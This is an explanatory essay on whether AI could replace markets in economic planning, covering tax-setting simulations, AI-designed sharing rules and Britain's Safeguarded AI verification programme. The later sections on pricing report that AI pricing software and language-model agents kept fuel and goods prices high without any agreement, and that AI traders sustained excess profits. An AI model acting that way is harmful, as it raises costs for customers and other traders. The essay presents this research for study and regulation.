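Choosing between different ways of making each product is much harder. In an essay on Soviet planning, Cosma Shalizi estimated that computing an optimal plan for 12 million products would take about a thousand years, even if a problem a thousandth of the size took one second. But a planner could stop long before the optimum, because a plan only has to be better than the alternative.

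Cottrell and Cockshott also suggest using neural networks to find good plans without solving all the equations. Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies*, a critical essay, reports that they compare this to the way a butterfly hunts for nectar efficiently without such calculations. But evolution shaped the butterfly's behaviour over millions of generations, in which bad foragers left fewer offspring, and a planning network would also need some way to tell good plans from bad ones.

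Computing power is therefore the weakest of the objections, and Hayek's argument did not depend on it.

### Prices that exist only because people trade

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computation cannot replace the discoveries people make by competing in a market. Boettke, in *The Wisdom of the Market*, explains that prices result from real exchanges, so the knowledge they contain does not exist without those exchanges. For example, a firm bidding for a used lathe will send someone to inspect it, because overpaying would cost the firm money. If a planning office merely asked the firm what the lathe was worth, the firm would have much less reason to find out.

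Pirrong points out that this undermines Sandbu's suggestion that AI could learn what people want by collecting prices from huge numbers of transactions. If AI allocated resources instead, those transactions would stop, and so would the supply of new data. Past data would also go out of date as machines broke down and workers found better ways to use them.

The economist Lynne Kiesling adds, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, that a machine can compute costs only after someone has told it what matters. Kirill Pshinnik, who co-founded an online programming school, made a similar point to Kommersant about the Chinese proposals, saying that the main question is who chooses the goals, the data and the measures of success. So people have to supply an objective, but a planner might still be able to learn what they value by watching what they choose.

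Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the view that technology makes no difference to whether planning is feasible. One reply to the case against planning is to keep the kinds of trade that produce the most useful data. Shops could still sell consumer goods at varying prices, so a planner would see what people gave up to get them. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* proposes combining algorithms with rules that people control, so that the plan can reflect their practical knowledge and values.

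Much of the United States runs its electricity supply on such a mixture of planning and markets. A regional operator collects offers from power producers and bids from buyers, which differ by location and sometimes by five-minute period. A program then works out which plants should run. Pirrong notes the resemblance to Lange's scheme. The calculation is central, but the offers come from companies that lose money if they misjudge their costs. Boettke's argument is therefore stronger against a plan that abolishes trade in machines, land and firms than against one that uses bids as its inputs.

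Sandbu's case also depends on how well AI can predict people's behaviour, and recent progress there is impressive. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

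Contest questions have clear answers, and the forecasters do not decide what happens. A planner would have to predict the effects of its own decisions, in an economy unlike the one that produced its training data. It would also need forecasts for millions of products that no contest covers. The results support using AI to forecast demand in the present economy, but they are little evidence of whether it could replace market prices.

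### Getting honest reports

Zou lists getting truthful reports and stopping people from gaming measures among the serious problems for AI planning. Soviet managers hid what their factories could do because reporting it honestly would have brought higher targets. An AI planner could check reports against electricity use, deliveries and satellite images, which would make some lies harder. But Pirrong notes that even private firms struggle to find out what their own employees know, and that much of accounting and pay design is an attempt to find out.

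Economists have designed payment rules under which participants cannot gain by lying. Suppose two factories want the only spare crane, which is worth 70 to factory A and 50 to factory B. The planner gives it to the factory that reports the higher value and charges that factory the amount the other reported. If both tell the truth, A gets the crane for 50. A cannot lower this price by changing its report. If B claimed 80, it would win but pay 70 for something worth 50 to it. This is a Groves mechanism, in which each participant's payment reflects the loss it causes others.

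The rule works only if managers care about the payment, and the manager of a state factory might not if its ministry covers its losses. The rule also fails if the factories collude. B could report zero so that A gets the crane for nothing, and they could share the saving.

Fernández Salguero tested a simpler rule on 1,500 simulated users who asked a planner for resources. Each user received a share proportional to its request, with penalties for requests that differed from an auditor's estimate. When all the users exaggerated, they did worse on average than when all were honest, and the audit caught 91% of them. Fernández Salguero warns that the rule is not a Groves mechanism and that the test did not examine what happens when only one user lies.

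The formula for the rule shows why that matters. Take a user with average needs, and suppose that the auditor's estimate is correct and everyone else is honest. If the user asks for m times what it needs, its score is

m − 0.42(m − 1)² − P,

where P is 0.38m if the request is more than 24% too high, and zero otherwise. An honest request scores 1. Asking for twice the true need scores 0.82, so a big lie doesn't pay. But asking for 20% too much scores 1.18, and the audit misses it. In the experiment, the exaggerations ranged from 15% to 140%, so most were large enough to catch. And because everyone exaggerated at once, much of the advantage cancelled out.

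Better data could still make audits more accurate and allow a stricter limit. But a strict limit would also punish honest managers whose needs had changed in ways the auditor missed, and the planner most needs to hear from managers in those cases.

### Products nobody has asked for

A plan can allocate only products that its planners have thought of. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli) argues that this makes central planning impossible in principle, whatever AI can do. On this view, an AI system can find ways to reach a goal someone gives it, but it doesn't set new goals as entrepreneurs do, so a planned economy would lose the people who discover new things to produce.

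That distinction is hard to maintain. An entrepreneur who invents a product to get rich is also pursuing a goal they already had. An AI system told to make people's lives easier could likewise propose something nobody had asked for, and AI already designs proteins that have never existed.

A more practical version of the objection concerns who decides which ideas to try. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 10% chance of convincing any particular backer. A single planning office would then have a 10% chance of funding it, but with ten backers who judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The ten backers will also fund more bad ideas, but as Boettke notes, entrepreneurs who bet wrongly bear the cost.

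A planned economy could copy part of this by giving several public funds their own budgets and letting them compete. It would have to make sure that the funds judged proposals differently. If they all used the same AI model, they would tend to reject the same ideas, and having several funds would achieve little.

### When AI moves knowledge to headquarters

The most detailed economic model in this debate is about firms, not countries. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should own an asset when AI makes local knowledge transferable. One example is a café chain with two local managers and a headquarters.

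A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so the reward for it depends on how the parties later divide the income. The model uses the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint income. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three parties could join.

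Headquarters and the two managers can join in six possible orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what that manager could earn alone, because the model does not let the two managers work together without headquarters. In one, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two, the manager joins last. The reward for extra effort is therefore the sum of one half of what that effort would add alone, one sixth of what it would add with headquarters only, and one third of what it would add with everyone present.

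Let v be the value that a little more effort adds when a manager who owns one café works with headquarters. Working alone, the manager would get αv from the same effort, where α is between 0 and 1. If headquarters owned both cafés instead, the manager would get nothing alone. But headquarters could coordinate the two cafés, so the effort would add λv when the manager and headquarters worked together. What the effort adds with everyone present is the same either way. Central ownership gives the manager a stronger reason to make the effort if

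λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2,

which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination has to make the effort at least 60% more valuable. If α is 1, coordination has to make it four times as valuable. Central ownership also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so it can be better overall even when λ is somewhat below the threshold.

Now suppose that the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, as Hayek thought it would, instead of going with the café as assumed so far. Owning the second café then adds nothing to what headquarters can do with the first manager, because the second café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. The gain from λ disappears, but a manager who owns a café can still earn something alone, so local ownership is better. If AI can record what the managers know and pass it to headquarters, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

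Headquarters must also be able to use all that information. If it can process only K of N cafés, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K)[1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the threshold is 12.0 if headquarters can process 10 of them, 2.4 if it can process 50, and 1.2 if it can process all 100. AI that reads more reports at once would raise K and make central ownership more attractive.

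This is a good argument that AI could enlarge firms, but a poor one for a national plan. The model is about who owns particular assets. It includes no rival that could take customers from a chain whose headquarters runs it badly, and it doesn't explain how anyone would set prices for the whole economy. A real café chain can look up the market price of coffee beans. The model also treats transferring knowledge as a technical matter, although managers who lose bargaining power by sharing what they know have a reason to withhold some of it.

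The early evidence is mostly about retailing and older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and later decided centrally what each should stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research linking heavier spending on information technology to larger firms. But these trends began long before modern AI and have other causes, such as investors buying and combining small firms. When the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, the shop did not make a profit.

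Some forces would still favour local decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare situations with little data, skills that depend on touch or reading faces, and decisions that can't wait for a distant controller. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, for example, so a rover has to make some decisions itself. People may also insist on a human judge or doctor, and AI can give a local owner expertise that only headquarters used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect AI to centralise decisions considerably if it keeps improving.

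DBx (2026) quotes Thinking Machines, an AI company that cited Hayek to argue that productive knowledge is too local and short-lived for a central intelligence to gather. Whether that remains true will depend partly on how much of people's work AI systems can observe.

### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero compared planning and markets in a simulated economy with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an error of about 3%, solved the input-output equations and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjusted their output to prices over ten rounds. An improved version of the market had smoother prices and larger reserves against shortages. The simulation scored each system on 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and environmental damage.

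| System | Average loss in 10 initial economies | Average loss in 5 further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Market | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Improved market | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The planner won in every economy and under all 25 ways of weighting the losses. A search found no conditions in which the improved market would win. But Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning is better, because the simulation favoured the planner in several ways.

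The most serious problem was that many sectors had no firms. The program assigned each firm to a sector at random, which would leave an average of

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59

sectors empty. In one representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, had no firm. New firms could not enter them, however high prices rose. The program gave these sectors a small supply from other sources, but the planner could order production in every sector without first having to build a factory there.

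The two systems also faced different physical rules. The planner accounted for the inputs each sector needed, while firms in the market could produce without buying any. That should have helped the market, but another flaw helped the planner. The program compared each sector's total output with consumer demand, without subtracting what other industries would use. In the coal and steel example, this would count all 111 units of steel as available to consumers, who wanted 50, although industry needed the other 61.

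The scoring also favored the planner. The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so no test could reveal any. Protecting essential supplies counted heavily in the score, but the program gave only the planner a rule for doing so. In a simulated fuel shortage, 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78% under the market. A market with public reserves or emergency rationing might have done much better.

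Another 100 simulated economies gave the same ranking, but they had the same flaws, so they did not make the comparison fairer. Fernández Salguero recommends giving both systems the same production technology, letting firms enter empty sectors, and using data from a real economy. Until someone does this, the simulation is more useful for designing a fair comparison than for predicting which system would do better.

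### The case for keeping decisions dispersed

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu considered what would follow if AI could do all the market's calculations. He thinks this is a very big "if", partly because Hayek was concerned with how people create information as well as how they use it. But even a planner with enough information might use it badly. Stalin's government knew enough about the harvest to take as much grain as possible from Ukrainian farmers, and it caused the famine of the early 1930s by doing so, not by miscalculating. Better predictions would not have protected the farmers from a government with that objective.

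Acemoglu also sees a threat to Hayek's argument from private companies. If most people rely on a few companies' AI for information, a market economy could lose much of the variety of knowledge that Hayek valued, even without government planning. Control of data also makes it harder for new companies to compete.

Hayek's followers have often used his work to oppose regulation, but Acemoglu concludes that keeping decisions dispersed may now require more regulation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe rules that could help. Competition authorities could block mergers, privacy laws could limit how much data one company may pool, and governments could require companies to let customers take their data to a rival.

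## AI that sets taxes, shares and prices

Researchers and companies have let AI make some economic decisions, though nobody has put it in charge of a national economy. AI programs have set income tax in simulated economies, divided money among volunteers and priced petrol for German drivers. Economists call the design of rules for such decisions mechanism design, and *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to do it with neural networks. A designer has to allow for people pursuing their own goals, because a rule that looks good on past data can fail once people respond to it.

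### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Suppose a tax office has to raise 30 coins a year from each worker. Its records show that workers earn 100 coins each under a 20% tax, so it expects a 30% tax to raise 30 coins. But these workers work less when they keep less of their pay, and their pre-tax income is 125 coins times the share they keep. Under a 30% tax, each worker earns 87.5 coins and the office collects only 26.25.

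The office could correct its forecast every year by assuming that workers will earn what they earned the year before:

| Year | Income forecast | Tax rate | Actual income | Tax raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 30.0% | 87.5 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 34.3% | 82.1 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 82.1 | 36.5% | 79.3 | 29.0 |
| Eventually | 75.0 | 40.0% | 75.0 | 30.0 |

The economist Robert Lucas described this kind of failure in 1976. According to the Lucas critique, a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

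The general form of this problem is called reflexivity, and computer scientists study it under the name performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues formalised performative prediction in 2020. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they call a prediction performatively stable if it is accurate about the world that results from acting on it. In the example, a forecast that workers will earn 75 coins is stable, because it leads to a 40% tax, under which they do earn 75.

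But a forecast of 50 coins is stable too, because it leads to a 60% tax, under which workers earn exactly 50. The office would raise its 30 coins and see no error in its forecasts, yet workers would have 20 coins left after tax instead of 45. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a well-calibrated predictor can still lead people to the worst outcome.

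The tax office therefore needs to know how people would behave at rates it has never tried. It could study this in a simulation, a laboratory or a real market.

### Workers and a tax-setter that learn together

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a simulated economy in which both the AI planner and the taxpayers learn. Either four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets the tax rate for every income bracket. The program shares the revenue equally among the workers.

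The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning. Training them together is unstable, because each change in the tax changes which behaviour is best for the workers, and each change in their behaviour changes which tax is best. The researchers therefore first trained the workers on random tax rates, so that they could respond sensibly to almost any tax schedule before the planner began to optimise.

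In the main experiment, the planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers earn, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy that produces 100 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 50, as does one that produces 62.5 coins with an equality of 0.8. Under this formula, raising equality from 0.5 to 0.8 makes up for losing more than a third of output, a judgement that many voters would dispute.

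The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It sets the tax on an extra coin of income at

T′ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + ae).

Here G is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, relative to an extra coin for the average person. The number a describes how quickly high earners become rarer as income rises. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. The formula allows for people's responses, but someone has to supply the right value of e.

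In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the AI planner found nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the trading economy it beat the formula by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the objective was instead the workers' average wellbeing, weighted toward the poor, the gains were 8% and 2%. Because the advantage was smaller with more workers, it may not hold in a real economy, which has millions.

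On average, the AI planner set its highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above. High earners among the simulated workers learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years. For example, if the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on anything more, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total, while one who earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second pays only 80. Workers did not shift income in this way under a stylised version of the American tax schedule, whose rates rise with income. The AI planner still scored best overall.

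The simulation also showed how ordinary statistics can mislead a tax office. A standard analysis of the workers' incomes and taxes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. With G = 0.5 and a = 2, the formula sets a tax rate of 22% using the first value and 8% using the second. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade. When the tax on the best builder rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers' incomes fell too, although none of them earned enough to pay the higher rate.

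Zheng and colleagues say that their method escapes the Lucas critique by design, because the simulated workers adapt to every policy. This is true only of the responses that the simulation allows. The workers can move income from one year to the next, but they can't emigrate, hide their earnings or campaign against the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise cautions that the reported gains depend on the chosen measure of welfare and on people having no options outside the model. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for use in real policy.

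### Language models as taxpayers

More recent simulations use language models as the workers, in the hope that they will behave more like people. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of a small model different jobs, incomes and opinions, based partly on American census data. One played a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and another copy of the model set the taxes.

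The planner did better when tax years were longer. It reached 90% of the best welfare the researchers could find when each year lasted 128 steps, but only 62% when each lasted 8. In the shorter years, it evaluated each tax schedule before the workers had finished adapting to it. Real people can take years to retrain or move house, so a real planner might have to wait much longer to judge a schedule accurately.

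The Saez schedule did better than the AI's in both reported comparisons, although the abstract claims that the AI improved on the Saez formula. With seven tax brackets, the AI's schedule scored 93% higher than current American rates, and the Saez schedule scored 114% higher. The researchers obtained both Saez schedules by adjusting the AI's solution, so the AI provided a useful starting point.

We can't infer much about real taxpayers from those large percentages. In the seven-bracket test, a worker's score could fall by half if the language model rated someone with that job and those opinions as dissatisfied with the tax. Much of the gain may therefore reflect a small model's guesses about what entrepreneurs and teachers resent. The workers also had fewer ways to respond than those in the AI Economist, because they could change their hours but not trade. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another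 language-model planner, also tested in simulation, raised equality without much loss of productivity.

### A sharing rule that won the vote

Researchers at DeepMind tested rules designed by an AI on people playing for real money. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which groups of four played an online game of ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so everyone is tempted to hold back even though the group gains from every contribution.

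The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like earlier participants. They then used reinforcement learning to find a sharing rule that won the most votes from these imitation players. Finally, new groups of people played under the AI's rule and an alternative, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

| Alternative to the AI's rule | How it divided the fund | Share who preferred the AI's rule |
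|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% of 776 votes |
| Libertarian | Each player's own contribution, plus 60% | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Human referees | As trained players chose, with £2 for every vote they won | 63.3% of 244 players |
| "Rational" AI rule | Mostly to the poorer players, when starting amounts were unequal | 57.2% of 736 players |

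The AI's rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4% of the vote.

The "rational" rule illustrates the Lucas critique in a laboratory. The researchers trained it in the same way, except that the simulated players sought only to maximise their own earnings. It gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. But when real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. Testing the rule on people exposed a mistake that the simulation had missed. The experiment could not show responses that take longer than a half-hour game, or that the game did not allow, such as leaving the group.

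### What a majority vote leaves open

A vote shows how many people prefer a rule but not how much it matters to them. If a rule gives three players one extra coin each and takes ten from the fourth, it could win three votes to one and leave the group seven coins poorer. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, which the vote alone can't determine.

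Karten and colleagues saw such a majority form in one of their simulations. Three workers elected one of themselves to set the taxes each year. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

The outcome of a vote also depends on who takes part and what the options are. Participants in the sharing game came from Britain and the United States, and each compared only two rules. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected officials should decide whether to adopt a policy.

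### Keeping a common pool alive

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the same group later dropped the vote and had the AI maximise what players earned over a whole game. Groups of four shared a pool that held at most 200 units. In each round, the planner divided resources from the pool among the players, who chose how much to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, so the pool kept its size if players gave back 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they received. The game ended if the pool ran out.

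Equal shares usually led to collapse, because players could keep everything and still receive as much as the others. Giving each player a share proportional to what they had last returned kept more games going. But anyone who returned nothing received nothing, and had nothing to return in the next round. No game under this rule finished with all four players still active.

The AI planner did much better. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back. In 65% of its games, at least one player was still active after 40 rounds, and in more than half of those games all four were. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their shares were more equal.

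The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. If R is the size of the pool, the rule shares a fraction

w = (R/200)²²

of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. With 180 units in the pool, it shares only 10% equally. With 195 units it shares 57% equally, and with a full pool everything. The rule therefore rewards contributors until the pool has recovered, then lets everyone back in.

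The simple rule earned players about as much as the original AI planner. After further training, the AI earned them more but divided the earnings less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the AI's goal. Still, the result suggests a modest use for AI planners in finding good policies that people can then write down, debate and run themselves.

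### Software at German petrol stations

Companies can use AI to set prices without a vote or a researcher's permission. In Germany, pricing software that learns from data became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them.

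No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four signs: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these shifted sharply within four weeks, the researchers counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of them changed in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

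Margins at the stations that bought the software might have risen without it. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if headquarters changed other parts of their pricing at the same time.

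The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. The price at the pump rises by a much smaller percentage. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents.

After every station in an area had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast matching can remove the reason to cut prices, even though it may look like fierce competition. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, which earns them €100 each. One cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 600 litres a day from the other, so it makes €128 a day. If the rival takes a week to react, the cut brings in an extra €196. If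 the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the first station sells its usual 1,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and makes only €80 a day.

Neither station would then gain if its program cut the price. Each program is choosing the best price for its own station, and drivers pay more without anyone having planned it. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the stations or the software companies.

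### When separate programs keep prices high

In simulations, programs can reach high prices without being told to. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 for Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, and Fish and colleagues have since studied it in language models.

The prices that AI sets depend heavily on how a company sets up its program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. They first paired seven conventional learning programs in all 28 possible ways, including each with itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairs had driven prices close to cost.

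When two copies of a language model were given the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round, they could keep prices well above cost. When models were given only summaries of past results and changed their pricing occasionally, competition pushed prices down. In some mixed pairs, one model kept returning to a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the effects of its competitor, the information it receives and how often it changes its pricing.

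Differences between sellers can also break the pattern. Suppose two sellers share a profit of 100 per round at the high price, or 50 each. Either can undercut the other and take almost 100 once, after which the price falls to cost and neither earns anything. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction d of this round's, keeping the high price is worth

50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d).

This is less than 100 whenever d is below 1/2, so one impatient seller is enough to end the high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, and notes that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical programs.

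Similar behaviour appears in simulated financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, trained AI traders that had private information about an asset's value. The traders sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". One mechanism was a price-trigger strategy, in which a large enough price movement sets off a period of more aggressive trading. This discourages each trader from competing too hard.

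Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. That is a fair point about the word, and perhaps about the law, but the other traders lose the same amount whether or not their opponents agreed on anything.

Sellers can also exploit AI shopping agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso (2026) in which an online platform and its sellers separately learn to take advantage of the agents' biases. For example, if agents tend to buy the first product listed, the platform can charge more for the top position and sellers can raise their prices to pay for it. Shoppers end up worse off, even though the platform and the sellers never made a deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market in which researchers can test buying and selling agents for such weaknesses.

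### Catching the problem before customers pay for it

Real markets include every response people make, even those that no simulation or experiment allowed for. But the effects of AI are hard to separate from everything else going on in a market. Customers have also already paid by the time anyone measures those effects, and the German results appeared years after the software did.

Economists at Brazil's competition authority examined a fuel-pricing program called Aprix and found a modest price increase and a risk of coordination, according to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026). They did not find a cartel, and they warned that factors other than the program could explain the higher prices at stations that used it.

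CCentral's *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports that drivers in California sued several fuel companies in June 2026 over shared software called Kalibrate. The court has not yet tested their claims. The drivers rely partly on a new state law. According to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, the law covers pricing software that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data. Such a law may not apply to two companies whose separate programs each learn that price cuts are unprofitable. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws do not forbid a company from adopting such a program on its own.

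They suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish a rival's price cut to keep prices high. Such a test would catch the behaviour seen in Germany. But Bichler and colleagues found that the same language model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information it gets, how often it acts and which rivals it faces. Regulators would therefore have to test each program as the company runs it, against the kinds of rivals it will meet, and repeat the test when those rivals change their software.

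## Safeguarded AI: proving a plan safe before acting

Testing a pricing program against simulated rivals shows only how it behaves in the situations the testers try. Testing is also a slow way to show that a program is very safe. If a program fails at random once in a million runs on average, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in the first million. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million runs without a failure.

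Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should have to prove that a plan is safe before anyone carries it out. Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes what could happen after each action.
- A safety specification defines exactly what must not happen, or how small its probability must be.
- A verifier checks the plan against the specification in the world model. It returns a proof, or an upper limit on the chance of harm.

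A plan can completely satisfy a specification, but not an objective such as "catch as many fish as possible". Once a plan meets the specification, the planner has nothing to gain by going further.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the plan, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof that the plan is safe, and people can inspect a program that short. Finding the proof may still be extremely hard. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Kleppmann argues that proofs are an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce.

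Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. A black-box neural network that simulates the world, such as GraphCast for weather, is a level 1 world model on a scale from 0 to 5. World models that experts have fully audited reach level 3. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom.

### A plan for a power grid

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, suggests specifications such as keeping voltage above a set level or always having a certain number of minutes of backup power. As a simpler example, suppose a town needs 100 megawatts for the next hour, and an AI system proposes running three generators that can each supply 50.

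In the world model, each generator has a probability p of 1 in 2,000 of failing during the hour, independently of the others. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a shortage. A shortage requires at least two failures, so the verifier calculates

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.00000075.

This is below one in a million, so the plan passes. A cheaper plan with only two generators would cause a shortage if either failed. The chance of that is about one in a thousand, so the verifier rejects it.

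Now suppose that all three generators have switches that disconnect them when the voltage is too high, and that the voltage gets that high once in 10,000 hours. If the model leaves out these shutdowns, the true chance of a shortage is more than 130 times the verifier's figure. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the generators only fail independently.

The Iberian blackout shows how easily a model could omit the cause of a failure. Dalrymple's article, published in June 2025, a few weeks after the blackout, reported that experts at Spain's grid operator suspected fluctuating renewable supply and problems with synchronisation. Investigators later blamed high voltage. A specification based on the early explanation might not have covered high voltage, and Dalrymple's example of a voltage rule would not exclude it, because the rule sets only a minimum.

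Dalrymple acknowledges that the guarantee holds only while the real grid matches the model. The proposal therefore includes a monitor that compares new measurements with the model, and a backup controller that takes over if they disagree. In Spain, a backup controller would have had 27 seconds to act and would have needed equipment that could lower the voltage in that time.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

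(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A planner that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a whole day is only 97.2%. To guarantee that the day's risk stays below one in a million, ε would have to be about 1 in 288 million. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence in a model of a power grid.

### Britain's £59 million programme

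The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funds geoengineering research, set out to build such a system. ARIA (2024) committed £59 million over four years to a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director.

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's original plan, proposed building a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. The programme would demonstrate it in at least one narrow application worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains. Applications had to be well understood, measurable in detail and not too sensitive to their starting state, and they needed an existing method to serve as a baseline. These criteria would rule out much of economics and long-range weather forecasting, although the plan listed climate and weather prediction among the areas to explore.

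Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade AI developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In Dalrymple's rough model of developers' incentives, people expected this approach to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. The programme aimed to show that it could take less than 15 years and yield more than 5%.

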